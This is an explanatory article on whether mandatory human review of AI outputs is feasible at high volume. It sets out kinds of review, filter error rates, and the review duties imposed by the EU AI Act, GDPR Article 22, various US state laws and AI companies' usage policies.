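# Mandatory human review of AI outputs and its feasibility in high-volume software products

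## What does it mean for a person to review an AI output?

Human review of AI outputs means that a person checks what an AI system produces, either before or after anyone acts on it. An output is one answer, draft, score or recommendation that the system generates for one query. Some laws now require this review for some outputs. Checking ten drafted letters a day takes little work, but checking thousands of outputs an hour takes much more, and how much depends on what "review" means.

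Human review is usually called "human in the loop", but the phrase has several meanings. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to three separate traditions. In aviation, the human in the loop must prevent unintended harm; in the debate on autonomous weapons, that person authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, people's interactions with a system become material for further training. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) complain that computer scientists use the phrase both for an annotator who labels training examples, and so never handles a decision about a person, and for a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation but may go months without intervening in one. It is therefore safer to define each kind of check by when it happens as a query moves through a product.

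### One query, from request to complaint

Suppose a product handles 5,000 queries an hour, day and night, and 2% of its outputs are wrong. These figures are hypothetical and chosen for easy arithmetic. They give 120,000 outputs a day, of which 2,400 are wrong. One version of the product answers general questions from the public. The other scores people who apply for loans or jobs, and a bank or an employer reads the scores.

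| Stage | General questions | Applicant scoring | Checks that fit here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | A user types a question | An applicant's file arrives | Software scans the request |
| Generation | The model writes an answer | The model computes a score | Live supervision |
| Before release | The answer waits, usually for a moment | The score waits, perhaps for days | Verification tool, prior review, live supervision |
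| Release | The answer appears on the user's screen | The score reaches the bank or employer | Live supervision |
| Effect | The user believes the answer or acts on it | The applicant gets the loan or job, or does not | The reader's own judgment |
| Complaint | The user reports a bad answer | The applicant contests a refusal | Review on request |
| Afterwards | The answer sits in a log | The score sits in a log | Audit sample, verification tool |

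Software can check at more points along this path than people can. Microsoft's documentation for Foundry, its platform for building AI products, lists four points where automated filters can scan for problems: the user's input, the final output and, for agents (systems that take actions on their own), each call to an outside tool and each response from one. When a filter finds a problem, it can either attach a note to the content or attach a note and block the content. From here on, "verification tool" means software that tests an output after the system has generated it. This excludes filters on the user's input, since they run before there is an output to test.

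### Gates and switches

Prior review means that a person checks an output before the product releases it or anyone acts on it. This is the strict sense of "human in the loop". Baum and Laux call such a person a gate because the process yields no decision without that person's contribution. A mandatory sign-off counts as a gate however routine it becomes, so the term covers both a loan officer who spends half an hour on a file and one who clicks "approve" four hundred times in a morning.

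Live supervision means that a person watches a running system and can stop or correct it without approving each output. People often call this "human on the loop", and Baum and Laux call the person a switch. When the reviewer is away, outputs keep going out, whereas under prior review the reviewer is a gate and outputs wait for approval. Baum and Laux place this distinction between levels 5 and 6 of an older scale of automation. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it allows the human a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. The difference is only one step on the scale, but in a product with 5,000 outputs an hour it determines whether an overloaded reviewer causes a backlog or lets errors through.

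The same person can be required to approve some of a product's outputs before they take effect but only be able to override others, so there is often no single answer to whether the product has human review. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car that needs confirmation before it changes lanes, picks its own route unless the human overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. A lender could likewise have staff approve each refusal but only monitor acceptances.

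### Checks that come after release

Review on request means that a person reconsiders a decision after someone affected by it asks. It creates little work until somebody complains, but it misses everyone who does not know they have something to complain about.

An audit sample is a random selection of released outputs that people check to estimate the error rate. A sample of 1,000 from the illustrative product's 120,000 daily outputs would contain around 20 wrong ones. If the checkers caught all of them, they could place the true error rate between roughly 1% and 3%. The day's other 2,380 or so wrong outputs would go uncorrected. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own privacy watchdog, accepts sampling as a practical tool where volumes are high. However, its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) also warns that people whose cases fall outside the sample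 may suffer errors that nobody notices, especially if the system does worse for some groups than for others.

Staff can also read logs without drawing a random sample. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), tutors go through students' chats with an AI and give structured feedback on its answers. The student has normally read the answer by then, so the feedback can only improve later answers. The researchers expect this form of oversight to become more common because it scales. Hospitals may split the work between people. In an example from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a radiologist overrides a single faulty output and changes the report, a clinical safety officer looks for patterns across many cases, and a committee can restrict the AI to certain groups of patients.

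Regulators in Utah have arranged several of these checks in sequence for one product. Doctronic, a health technology company, runs an AI that renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a letter to the state's medical licensing board, sets out three phases. In the first, a licensed physician approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, a physician reviews each renewal soon after the AI has issued it. In the third, physicians check only a random sample. Throughout, the AI must pass complex or conflicting cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can ask for human review. Stanford's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, which summarises a commentary by the health law professor Michelle Mello, reports that physicians review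 renewals in real time for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000. The pilot was still in the first phase about three months after launch, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

A newer Utah pilot, in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments, has a similar design with smaller numbers. Doctors stay in the loop for the first 100 prescriptions, review the AI's work retroactively up to the 500th, and then check a sample (Sunil, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, 2026).

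The illustrative product generates 250 outputs every three minutes. Utah uses prior review as a trial period that ends once the system proves safe, which is feasible at almost any volume. A law that requires prior review of every output for as long as the product runs imposes a much heavier burden.

### Two meanings of "after the fact"

People often describe a check as happening "after the fact", which can mean after the output is generated or after it is released. Every check of an output happens after generation, but only a check made before release can stop an error from reaching the user.

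Amazon's Bedrock service can filter AI output either before or after sending it to the user. Many AI products stream their answers, showing text in pieces while the model is still writing. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, a page of Bedrock documentation, describes two modes for filtering this text. In synchronous mode, the service holds back each piece until the filter has scanned it, which adds some delay. In asynchronous mode, it sends each piece immediately and scans in the background. If the filter then finds something inappropriate, the service blocks the pieces that follow, but the user may already have read the inappropriate one. Asynchronous mode also doesn't support masking sensitive information, presumably because the information may already be on the user's screen.

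A review need not happen soon after an output is generated. Baum and Laux consider an organisation that releases its decisions only after a periodic batch review. The review may come hours or days after generation, but the reviewer can still change a decision before it takes effect, and they consider this the feature that matters. The EDPS calls the period in which a decision can still be changed the "critical window". In the applicant-scoring version, this window can be long because a score may wait in a queue before anyone sends a letter. In the general-question version, the text takes effect almost as soon as it is released, so the window closes when the text appears.

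A late check can still limit the damage. For example, a bank can reverse a refusal and apologise. A wrong answer about a drug dose is harder to repair once the user has taken the dose. In chat products, the user is often the only person who looks at the output. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that commercial providers disclose that their systems make mistakes and recommend that users check important information. This is a form of human review, but it happens after release and depends on a user who asked because they did not know the answer.

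### Hits and false alarms

Reviewers and tools sometimes let wrong outputs pass and sometimes flag correct ones as wrong. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer or tool flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs flagged.

If a tool with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5% (both invented) runs on the illustrative product for an hour, it flags 80 of the 100 wrong outputs and misses the other 20. It also flags 245 of the 4,900 correct outputs. Someone who then reads all 325 flagged outputs will find that about three out of four are correct. False alarms outnumber real errors, even at a 5% false alarm rate, because there are 49 correct outputs for every wrong one.

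The two rates usually move together. Microsoft lets customers choose how severe content must be before a filter flags it. At the "Low" setting the filter flags mild content and everything worse, and at "High" it flags only the most severe. For customers who find legitimate content blocked, Microsoft's advice includes testing other settings. A more lenient setting brings fewer false alarms and more misses. (Most of the risks on Microsoft's list are harmful content or attacks on the system, and an answer can be perfectly polite and still wrong.)

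### Volume and delay

Volume is the number of outputs per hour, and delay is how long a user waits for one of them. Problems with each call for different remedies. An assistant that answers five questions a day has no volume problem, but if its users expect a reply within two seconds, no person can check it in time, and hiring more people will not help. A lender that scores 5,000 applications an hour and promises an answer within two days has plenty of time to review each one, but its reviewers have an enormous amount to read. The general-question version has both problems, because it produces an output every 0.72 seconds and a user is waiting at the screen for each one.

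When outputs arrive faster than reviewers can clear them, the outputs are delayed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates approval of each decision as the strongest and slowest form of control, and adds that it degrades into rubber-stamping under high throughput. To keep the queue from growing, reviewers have to read less of each item. Agents make this worse because one query can set off a long series of actions, and the same work considers approval of each action "impossible by construction". The illustrative product is simpler, with one output per query.

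### Why the two versions differ in law

An organisation's legal duties depend on its role. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider builds an AI system, or has someone build it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. US laws often use the term "developer" instead of "provider". If a software company sells the applicant-scoring version to a bank, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The applicant is neither, and may never see the score.

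This is one reason to treat the two versions differently. A user who gets a wrong answer to a general question can at least see the answer, while an applicant with a wrong score sees only the refusal. Lawmakers in the United States often use the term "consequential decision" for decisions about access to things like work, credit, housing, health care or education, though the definition varies by statute. The AI Act instead lists high-risk uses and requires human oversight of the systems on that list. The list, on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* page, includes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, and systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those for detecting financial fraud. It does not include answering general questions. The same underlying model could power both versions, since the list classifies systems by their purpose.

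Having a person stand between an AI system's output and the applicant does not take the system off the high-risk list. The European Commission gives the example of a system that evaluates jobseekers for an agency. The agency's caseworkers use the results and may rely on them heavily to manage large volumes of applications. The Commission still classes the system as high-risk because its recommendations directly affect which candidates the agency refers to employers.

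## Which laws require a human check, and on which outputs?

A French data protection law of January 1978 barred public bodies and companies from relying solely on an automated profile of someone to make a decision that assessed their behaviour. The EU's data protection directive of 1995 gave people in every member state similar protection, covering automated evaluations of their creditworthiness and performance at work, among other things.

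In newer laws, many different events can create a legal duty to review. This event, the review trigger, largely determines whether the work grows with the number of queries. If a law requires a person to check every output, doubling the traffic doubles the reading. If a person only has to step in when an applicant contests a refusal, the work grows with the number of complaints. If the law requires only that someone oversee the system, traffic can rise tenfold without adding a reviewer, at least in theory.

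### Duties on the system

Article 14 of the AI Act sets out the human oversight that high-risk systems, such as the applicant-scoring version of the illustrative product, must have. It is mostly a design rule, requiring the provider to build the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking), interpret outputs correctly, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system with a button or similar control. The provider can build these measures into the software or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

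Article 26 sets out the duties of deployers, such as a bank that uses the scoring system. The bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, support them, and monitor the system in line with the provider's instructions. It may decide how to organise its staff for this, and the Act sets no ratio of overseers to outputs.

Article 14 does not appear to require a bank employee to approve every score. It lists what overseers must be able to do, and being able to reverse an output is different from having to review each one. The measures must also be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, which would make little sense if the Act required the same check everywhere. A stop button is also a tool for live supervision, since someone who approves each output can stop the system by withholding approval.

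The clearest evidence is Article 14(5), which does require people to confirm individual outputs. It covers remote biometric identification, such as cameras that pick a wanted person's face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If the cameras scan 5,000 faces an hour and report three matches (invented figures), the deployer needs at least six checks, so the work grows with the number of matches and hardly at all with the number of scans. The rule excludes systems that only confirm a claimed identity, such as a face scanner at an office door. EU or national law can also waive it in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate, and these fields seem the most likely to use such cameras. The Act's recitals reduce the burden further, since one of the two people can be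 the system's operator and an automatic log entry may be enough of a record.

Article 14 may still constrain high-volume deployers, because an overseer has to be able to disregard or reverse the output "in any particular situation". If the bank's software turns each score into a refusal letter within a second, an overseer can only reverse the decision after the letter has gone, and a regulator could reasonably doubt that such oversight is effective. The Act does not specify how much time an overseer needs, but a bank that holds its scores in a queue for a day could much more easily argue that its oversight is effective.

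None of this binds the product yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in July. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of the changes, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Annex III list, which include credit and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in some products regulated by existing EU safety law, such as toys or medical devices. A listed system already on the market on 2 December 2027 is exempt unless someone substantially modifies it afterwards, though providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A scoring company that launches in November 2027 and leaves its product unchanged could therefore sell it to banks for years without meeting Article 14, though this will be harder for companies that keep replacing the underlying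 model.

### Duties on decisions and requests

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

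A lender can comply with Article 22 in two ways. It can give a person a real part in every decision, which takes the decisions outside the article but makes the work grow with the number of applications. Or it can automate decisions under one of the exceptions and have staff available to handle objections, so that the work grows with the number of objections. At 5,000 applications an hour, the lender has an obvious reason to automate. The version that answers general questions rarely makes a decision about anyone, so Article 22 rarely applies to it.

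Adding a person at the bank may not be enough if that person mostly follows the score. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Schufa, a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign a contract. In the illustrative product, the company computing the scores could therefore be bound by Article 22 even though a bank employee signs every refusal. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, in a separate bill from the one that amended the AI Act. The new wording would let companies rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision.

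California makes the same choice explicit in its regulations on automated decisions, which were issued under the state's consumer privacy act and apply from 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), written for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, compares them with Colorado's new law. The California rules cover a system only if it substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that the business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. They therefore do not apply if a qualified person takes part in each decision. Otherwise, the business must let people opt out in favour of another process, or let them appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

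Many applicants will get neither. Zweifel-Keegan explains that the requirement does not apply to a system that an employer or college uses solely to assess ability to perform for a hiring or admission decision, if the system works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. That could exempt the illustrative product's job scoring while leaving its loan scoring covered. The rules also exclude smaller companies. They cover a business only if it has annual revenue above roughly $28 million, processes the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. At 120,000 outputs a day, the illustrative product would quickly pass the 100,000 threshold if most of its applicants were Californians.

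Colorado's law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, reaches further. It replaced a 2024 AI law that never took effect. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). It applies from 1 January 2027 and has no size threshold. If an automated system "materially influenced" a consequential decision that went against someone, such as a loan denial or an offer on much worse terms, the deployer must explain the decision and the person's rights within 30 days. If the person asks, the deployer must also offer human review and reconsideration "to the extent commercially reasonable". Because that qualifier makes the cost of review part of the legal test, a high-volume lender could argue that some reviews are too expensive to offer.

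A lender can still fall under the Colorado act even if staff look at the scores before a decision is made. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the act covers technology used to make, guide or assist a decision, so long as the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The attorney general's interim draft rules of 6 October 2026 go further and presume material influence whenever the decision-maker reviewed an output about the person and the outcome was consistent with it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that the presumption applies even when a trained reviewer reached the same conclusion independently. He argues that this weakens the incentive to have a reviewer at all. The objection has some force, although the draft lets a deployer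 rebut the presumption by showing that someone independently reviewed substantial information. Without the presumption, a lender could avoid the right to review by having an employee glance at each score.

The number of requests depends partly on how easy they are to make. Under the draft that the Colorado Attorney General (2026) filed in August, the notice of an adverse decision must contain a clearly labelled link to instructions for making a request. Deployers must offer at least two ways to submit requests and accept them at any hour. In one of the draft's examples, an employer uses an automated system to pick 10 of 87 candidates for interview. The other 77 receive notices that must explain their right to ask for human review. If all 77 asked, staff would have to reconsider almost nine in ten applications. A duty to review only on request can therefore still create a lot of work when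 refusals are common and requests are easy to make.

Enforcement will begin later than the act itself. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged Colorado's earlier AI law in federal court, and the US government joined the case on xAI's side. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) of 27 April, issued with the parties' agreement, bars the attorney general from enforcing that law or any replacement from the same legislative session. This applies to violations up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI must file that request within 28 days of the final adoption of the rules. If the attorney general adopts them on 1 January 2027, the last day the act allows, xAI will have until 29 January to file, and the court will rule some time after that.

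Until then the duty exists but nobody can enforce it, because the act gives the attorney general sole enforcement authority and creates no new right for individuals to sue. The order also permanently protects deployers from action over violations during that period. Crenshaw says that even afterwards the attorney general's office intends to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies come into compliance.

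California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, is narrower and applies when an employer disciplines or dismisses a worker. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026 as part of a package described in *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026). California statutes signed in September ordinarily take effect on the following 1 January. The year before, HR Dive reported, he had vetoed a bill that also covered hiring and promotion, objecting to its "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that use even innocuous tools.

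The new act bars employers from relying solely on an automated system for these decisions. It also requires human verification when a system assists with one, according to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, 2026), a press release by the bill's author. *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, 2026), a news article on the senator's site, describes a higher threshold, with a person required to review and corroborate the decision if the system was the "primary evaluator". The difference could be large for an employer whose managers consult a productivity score along with several other factors.

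On either account, the number of outputs has little effect on how many reviews the law requires. Software that rates warehouse workers 5,000 times an hour creates no duty to review until the employer wants to punish a worker. Each review may take a lot of work, though. The California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement (2026), analyzing the bill's March version, describes an independent investigation using evidence such as personnel files, peer reviews and witness interviews. Legislators later amended the bill.

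The EU also requires human involvement when users complain about content moderation on online platforms, but most posts never lead to a complaint.

### Duties on each output

Most of the laws that require a person to check outputs one by one come from US states, and most of them concern health. A federal rule on machine translation, 45 CFR 92.201, also requires human review in some cases. It took effect in July 2024 and applies to health programmes that receive money from the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes most hospitals. A qualified human translator must review a machine translation if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language. Discharge instructions probably always meet at least one of these conditions.

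The burden of this rule depends on how the hospital produces its text. A hospital can have a translator review one standard leaflet and then hand out ten thousand copies. When a chatbot writes a new answer for every patient and translates it into Vietnamese, each translation is a new text that no earlier review covers. If a hospital used the general-question version this way, the rule would require a translator to review nearly every medical answer.

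California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, does not let a health insurer's AI tool deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may determine medical necessity, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The natural reading is that software can still approve care without a clinician. The sentence about determinations would cover approvals too if read alone, but it refers back to an older provision about who may deny or modify a request. On that reading, an insurer that receives 5,000 requests an hour and would refuse one in ten (an invented rate) needs clinicians to decide 500 of them.

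Texas's SB 1188, which took effect in September 2025, allows a health care practitioner to use AI for diagnostic purposes, including treatment recommendations, only if the practitioner reviews all records created with AI to the standards of the Texas Medical Board. Because the requirement covers "all records," reviewing a sample is not enough. But the provision is about diagnosis, so it is less clear whether it applies to a tool that only types up a conversation between doctor and patient, though a cautious clinic would review those notes anyway.

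An Illinois law of August 2025 on AI in therapy combines a review duty with a ban. Licensed therapists may use AI to generate therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans only if they review and approve the output before use. They may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make independent therapeutic decisions, even with human review. Companies may not offer AI therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. For a chat product, such a ban is a bigger obstacle than a review duty, because the company cannot comply by hiring reviewers. California's September package also bars lawyers from handing core legal work, such as drafting briefs, to AI, according to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections*.

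California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, requires police departments to have a policy that any official report written wholly or partly with AI must disclose this and carry the officer's signature. By signing, the officer verifies that they have reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct. The department must also keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the final report, so a defence lawyer may be able to find out how much the officer changed.

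Under all five laws, the review work grows with the number of relevant outputs, but the reviewers do not always have to come from a central team. A company that sells report-writing software to police forces may produce 5,000 drafts an hour, but each draft goes to the officer who requested it and has to sign it, so every new user is also a new reviewer. The same is true of doctors in Texas and therapists in Illinois. By contrast, an insurer under SB 1120 has to find its own clinicians, and a hospital has to find translators, because a patient who needs a translation can hardly check it. For a high-volume product, whether users review their own outputs may matter more than how many outputs there are.

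### Review as a way out of another duty

Some laws require a label on AI-generated text but waive it if a person has reviewed the text. Article 50(4) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires deployers to disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty doesn't apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. A news site that publishes thousands of automated match reports or election summaries can therefore either label them or have an editor review them. The duty probably doesn't cover a product that answers users' general questions, because an answer shown to one user is not obviously a publication.

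California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, offers clinics and hospitals a similar option. If they use generative AI to write to patients about clinical information, the message must include a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a human, unless a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed it. In an online chat, the disclaimer must stay visible throughout. The law does not cover appointment reminders or bills.

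In practice, neither law limits volume. A clinic that sends 5,000 AI-written messages an hour can add the disclaimer to all of them at almost no cost and review none. It may prefer review because it wants accurate messages or fears that patients will distrust a message with a disclaimer, but the statute does not require it. A requirement to label outputs is easy to mistake for a requirement to review them, so a software company should read the exception before hiring reviewers.

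### Review required by contract

A company that builds its product on another firm's model also has to follow that firm's usage policy, and the large AI companies' policies require human review for some uses. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions without human review in fields such as employment, credit, housing, insurance and medicine. Google's policy of December 2024 rules out automated decisions that materially harm people's rights in high-risk fields without human supervision. Anthropic's policy, as revised in September 2025, covers advice and recommendations as well as decisions in fields such as law, health care and finance, and requires a qualified professional to review them before the customer releases or finalises them. This requirement applies to consumer products but not to products that businesses sell to each other. A start-up that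 answers 5,000 legal questions an hour for the public could break it without breaking any of the review laws above. The AI company can cut off a customer's access for a violation, but it cannot impose a fine.

Usage policies can also affect which laws apply. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), as amended on 6 May 2026, shortly before its passage, excludes technology that answers consumers' questions in natural language if it meets two conditions. The technology must not be marketed, configured or intended for consequential decisions, and an acceptable use policy must prohibit using its content in such decisions. If a landlord pastes rental applications into an excluded product and asks whom to reject, the landlord has broken the policy, and the company behind the product can point to the prohibition.

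### The duties sorted by trigger

The dates in the first column show when each duty took or takes effect. For laws that require review only on request, the last column assumes that people object at a steady rate, so the number of reviews rises with the number of decisions.

| Law or rule | Review trigger | Timing of review | Reviewer | Does the work grow with queries? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 (December 2027 or August 2028) | Use of a high-risk system | While the system runs | Trained person with authority, assigned by the deployer | Not directly |
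| AI Act, Article 14(5) (December 2027) | Each biometric match the deployer wants to act on | Before action | At least two competent people | With matches |
| GDPR, Article 22 (May 2018) | Objection to a solely automated, significant decision | After the decision | Person acting for the company responsible | With objections |
| California privacy rules (January 2027) | Opt-out or appeal | Before or after the decision | For appeals, a person who can overturn the decision | With opt-outs and appeals |
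| Colorado SB 26-189 (January 2027, enforcement stayed) | Request after an adverse decision | After the decision | Trained person who can override the decision | With requests |
| California SB 947 (signed September 2026) | Discipline or dismissal with help from an automated system | Before the employer acts | Human reviewer | With disciplinary cases |
| 45 CFR 92.201 (July 2024) | Machine translation of critical or complex health text | Before use, by implication | Qualified human translator | Yes, for each new text |
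| California SB 1120 (January 2025) | Denial, delay or change of care on medical necessity | Before the decision | Physician or other competent licensed professional | With refusals and changes |
| Texas SB 1188 (September 2025) | Each record created with AI in diagnostic use | Set by medical board standards | The practitioner using the AI | Yes, but users do the reviewing |
| Illinois therapy law (August 2025) | Each AI-generated recommendation or treatment plan | Before use | Licensed therapist | Yes, but users do the reviewing |
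| California SB 524 (January 2026) | Each police report written with AI | Before signature | The officer who prepared it | Yes, but users do the reviewing |
| AI Act, Article 50(4) (August 2026) | Publisher's wish to omit the AI label | Before publication | Editor or other reviewer | Only if the publisher chooses review |
| California AB 3030 (January 2025) | Clinic's wish to omit the disclaimer | Before sending | Licensed or certified provider | Only if the clinic chooses review |
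| AI companies' usage policies | Decisions, and sometimes advice, in high-risk fields | Before release under Anthropic's policy | Qualified professional under Anthropic's policy | Yes, within those fields |

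## What counts as a genuine review, and can software stand in for it?

If a bank employee clicks "approve" on four hundred scores in a morning, the clicks alone are unlikely to count as human review in California, the EU or Colorado. Whether the employee's work counts depends on how well they understood the scores, what else they read, and whether they could have decided otherwise.

### California's three conditions

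California's privacy regulations don't cover a decision if a human is involved in making it. According to Zweifel-Keegan, a reviewer counts as involved only if they understand what the output means and how to use it, analyse it alongside anything else relevant to the case, and have the power to decide differently as a result.

A new employee who knows that scores below 600 are "bad", but not what the score measures, fails the first condition. A clerk who sees the score but not the applicant's payslips, which are in another system, fails the second. An experienced analyst who can comment on refusals but can't reverse them fails the third. In each case the business has decided without human involvement, however many people handled the file, and must offer an opt-out or an appeal unless an exception applies.

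Only the second condition requires more work as traffic grows. A lender can train its staff and give them authority once, but they have to analyse every file. The conditions don't include a minimum time, so disputes will probably be about whether someone can analyse a file in, say, twenty seconds.

### The European tests

In guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, the EU's data protection regulators warned that companies cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by "fabricating" human involvement. If a lender's employee routinely applies automated profiles to people without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. The regulators expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. When an applicant contests an automated decision, the reviewer should also consider any new information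 the applicant provides.

Expert work on a system's design does not count as involvement in its decisions. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, discusses recruitment software that gives each candidate a "fit score". Hiring managers and psychologists help to design and configure the models behind the scores. The ICO says that this alone is not enough, because design happens long before anyone makes a decision about a particular candidate. This is a problem for high-volume products, because a company can pay for design work once and spread the cost over all its outputs, which come to about 44 million a year in the illustrative product.

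A company may also have to prove that its reviewers played a real part in the decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after its software found signs of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court considered their involvement little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications they had.

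Even a competent reviewer at the bank may not be enough, because under the Schufa ruling (case C-634/21) the score itself counts as the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case involved a person who was refused a loan after a poor score and asked Schufa about it. Schufa outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and argued that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal of a consumer loan almost every time.

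The Court of Justice was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, applicants could demand an explanation only from the lender, which usually doesn't know how the score works. The agency does know, but would not have to explain it.

California's conditions concern how one person handled one decision, whereas the Schufa ruling depends on how lenders treat scores in general. A few carefully reviewed files would not settle whether a lender draws strongly on a score, and the court did not say how often a lender must depart from the score to avoid doing so. The company behind the illustrative product has duties that depend on how its customers behave, so it would be wise to ask them how often they approve people with poor scores.

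### Colorado presumes that the score mattered

Colorado's attorney general adopted rules under the state's new act on 19 November 2026, although they are not yet final. Staney (2026), writing for recruiters in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, explains that the rules presume that software's rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person materially influenced a decision if the deployer reviewed it before or during that decision. The deployer must then either show that the output did not materially influence the decision or comply with the act.

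Hiding the scores from the decision-maker may not remove the software's influence. According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026), a law firm's summary of the August draft, the draft also presumed that an output influenced a decision if it set a threshold or limited the available options. If software picks ten of 87 candidates, a manager who interviews those ten without seeing any scores is still choosing from the software's list.

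To rebut the presumption, a deployer needs evidence about the person who made the decision. According to Staney, this includes evidence that the person independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the output, and had the authority, subject expertise and time reasonably necessary to do so. One example in the rules is a hiring manager who reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. An employer whose manager simply picks whoever the software ranked first, and consults no other evidence, cannot rebut it.

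The rules also accept evidence that the deployer made a decision inconsistent with the output, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. In the illustrative product, 2% of scores are wrong, so a perfect reviewer would agree with 98% of them. Over 50 files, that reviewer would have about a 36% chance of finding nothing to overturn, and would then look the same as someone who approves everything. Over 400 files, the chance falls below one in a thousand, so a complete lack of disagreement would be suspicious. But a company could make its records look better by telling staff to overturn a few scores at random, which would add errors.

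Staney doubts that many recruiting teams could produce the required evidence today, because they have tracked how fast recruiters work but never how they decide. A deployer also needs this evidence for every adverse decision it wants to keep outside the act. A hypothetical lender that refused 500 of its 5,000 applicants an hour would need evidence of 500 independent reviews. Most high-volume lenders will probably find it easier to accept that the act applies and wait for requests.

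### What happens after an applicant asks

After an applicant receives notice of an adverse decision, the lender must answer any request for more information within 15 days. If the applicant asks for human review, the lender must confirm the request within 10 days and complete the review within 45. These limits mostly remove the problem of delay, since no applicant expects an answer within seconds. Volume is still a problem, because a lender that receives more requests than its staff can handle will eventually miss the deadline.

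The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* requires that, whenever feasible, the reviewer be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. A lender with a single credit officer would have to rely on "whenever feasible". Reviewers also need training in the subject and in the information the software used, as well as protection from retaliation and from managers who want a particular result. The department revised the draft before adopting the rules, so some of these details may have changed.

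Under the draft, a review is meaningful only if it could change the outcome, and the reviewer has to work out which kind of review could do so. In one example, a property company declines to renew a tenant's lease because its software found violations of the rental agreement. The tenant has evidence that investigators cleared them of some of those violations. Testing the software would not help, because the software never had this information, so the reviewer has to consider the tenant's evidence. If instead the tenant has a clean record and the software had the correct data, the reviewer suspects a malfunction and has to examine the system.

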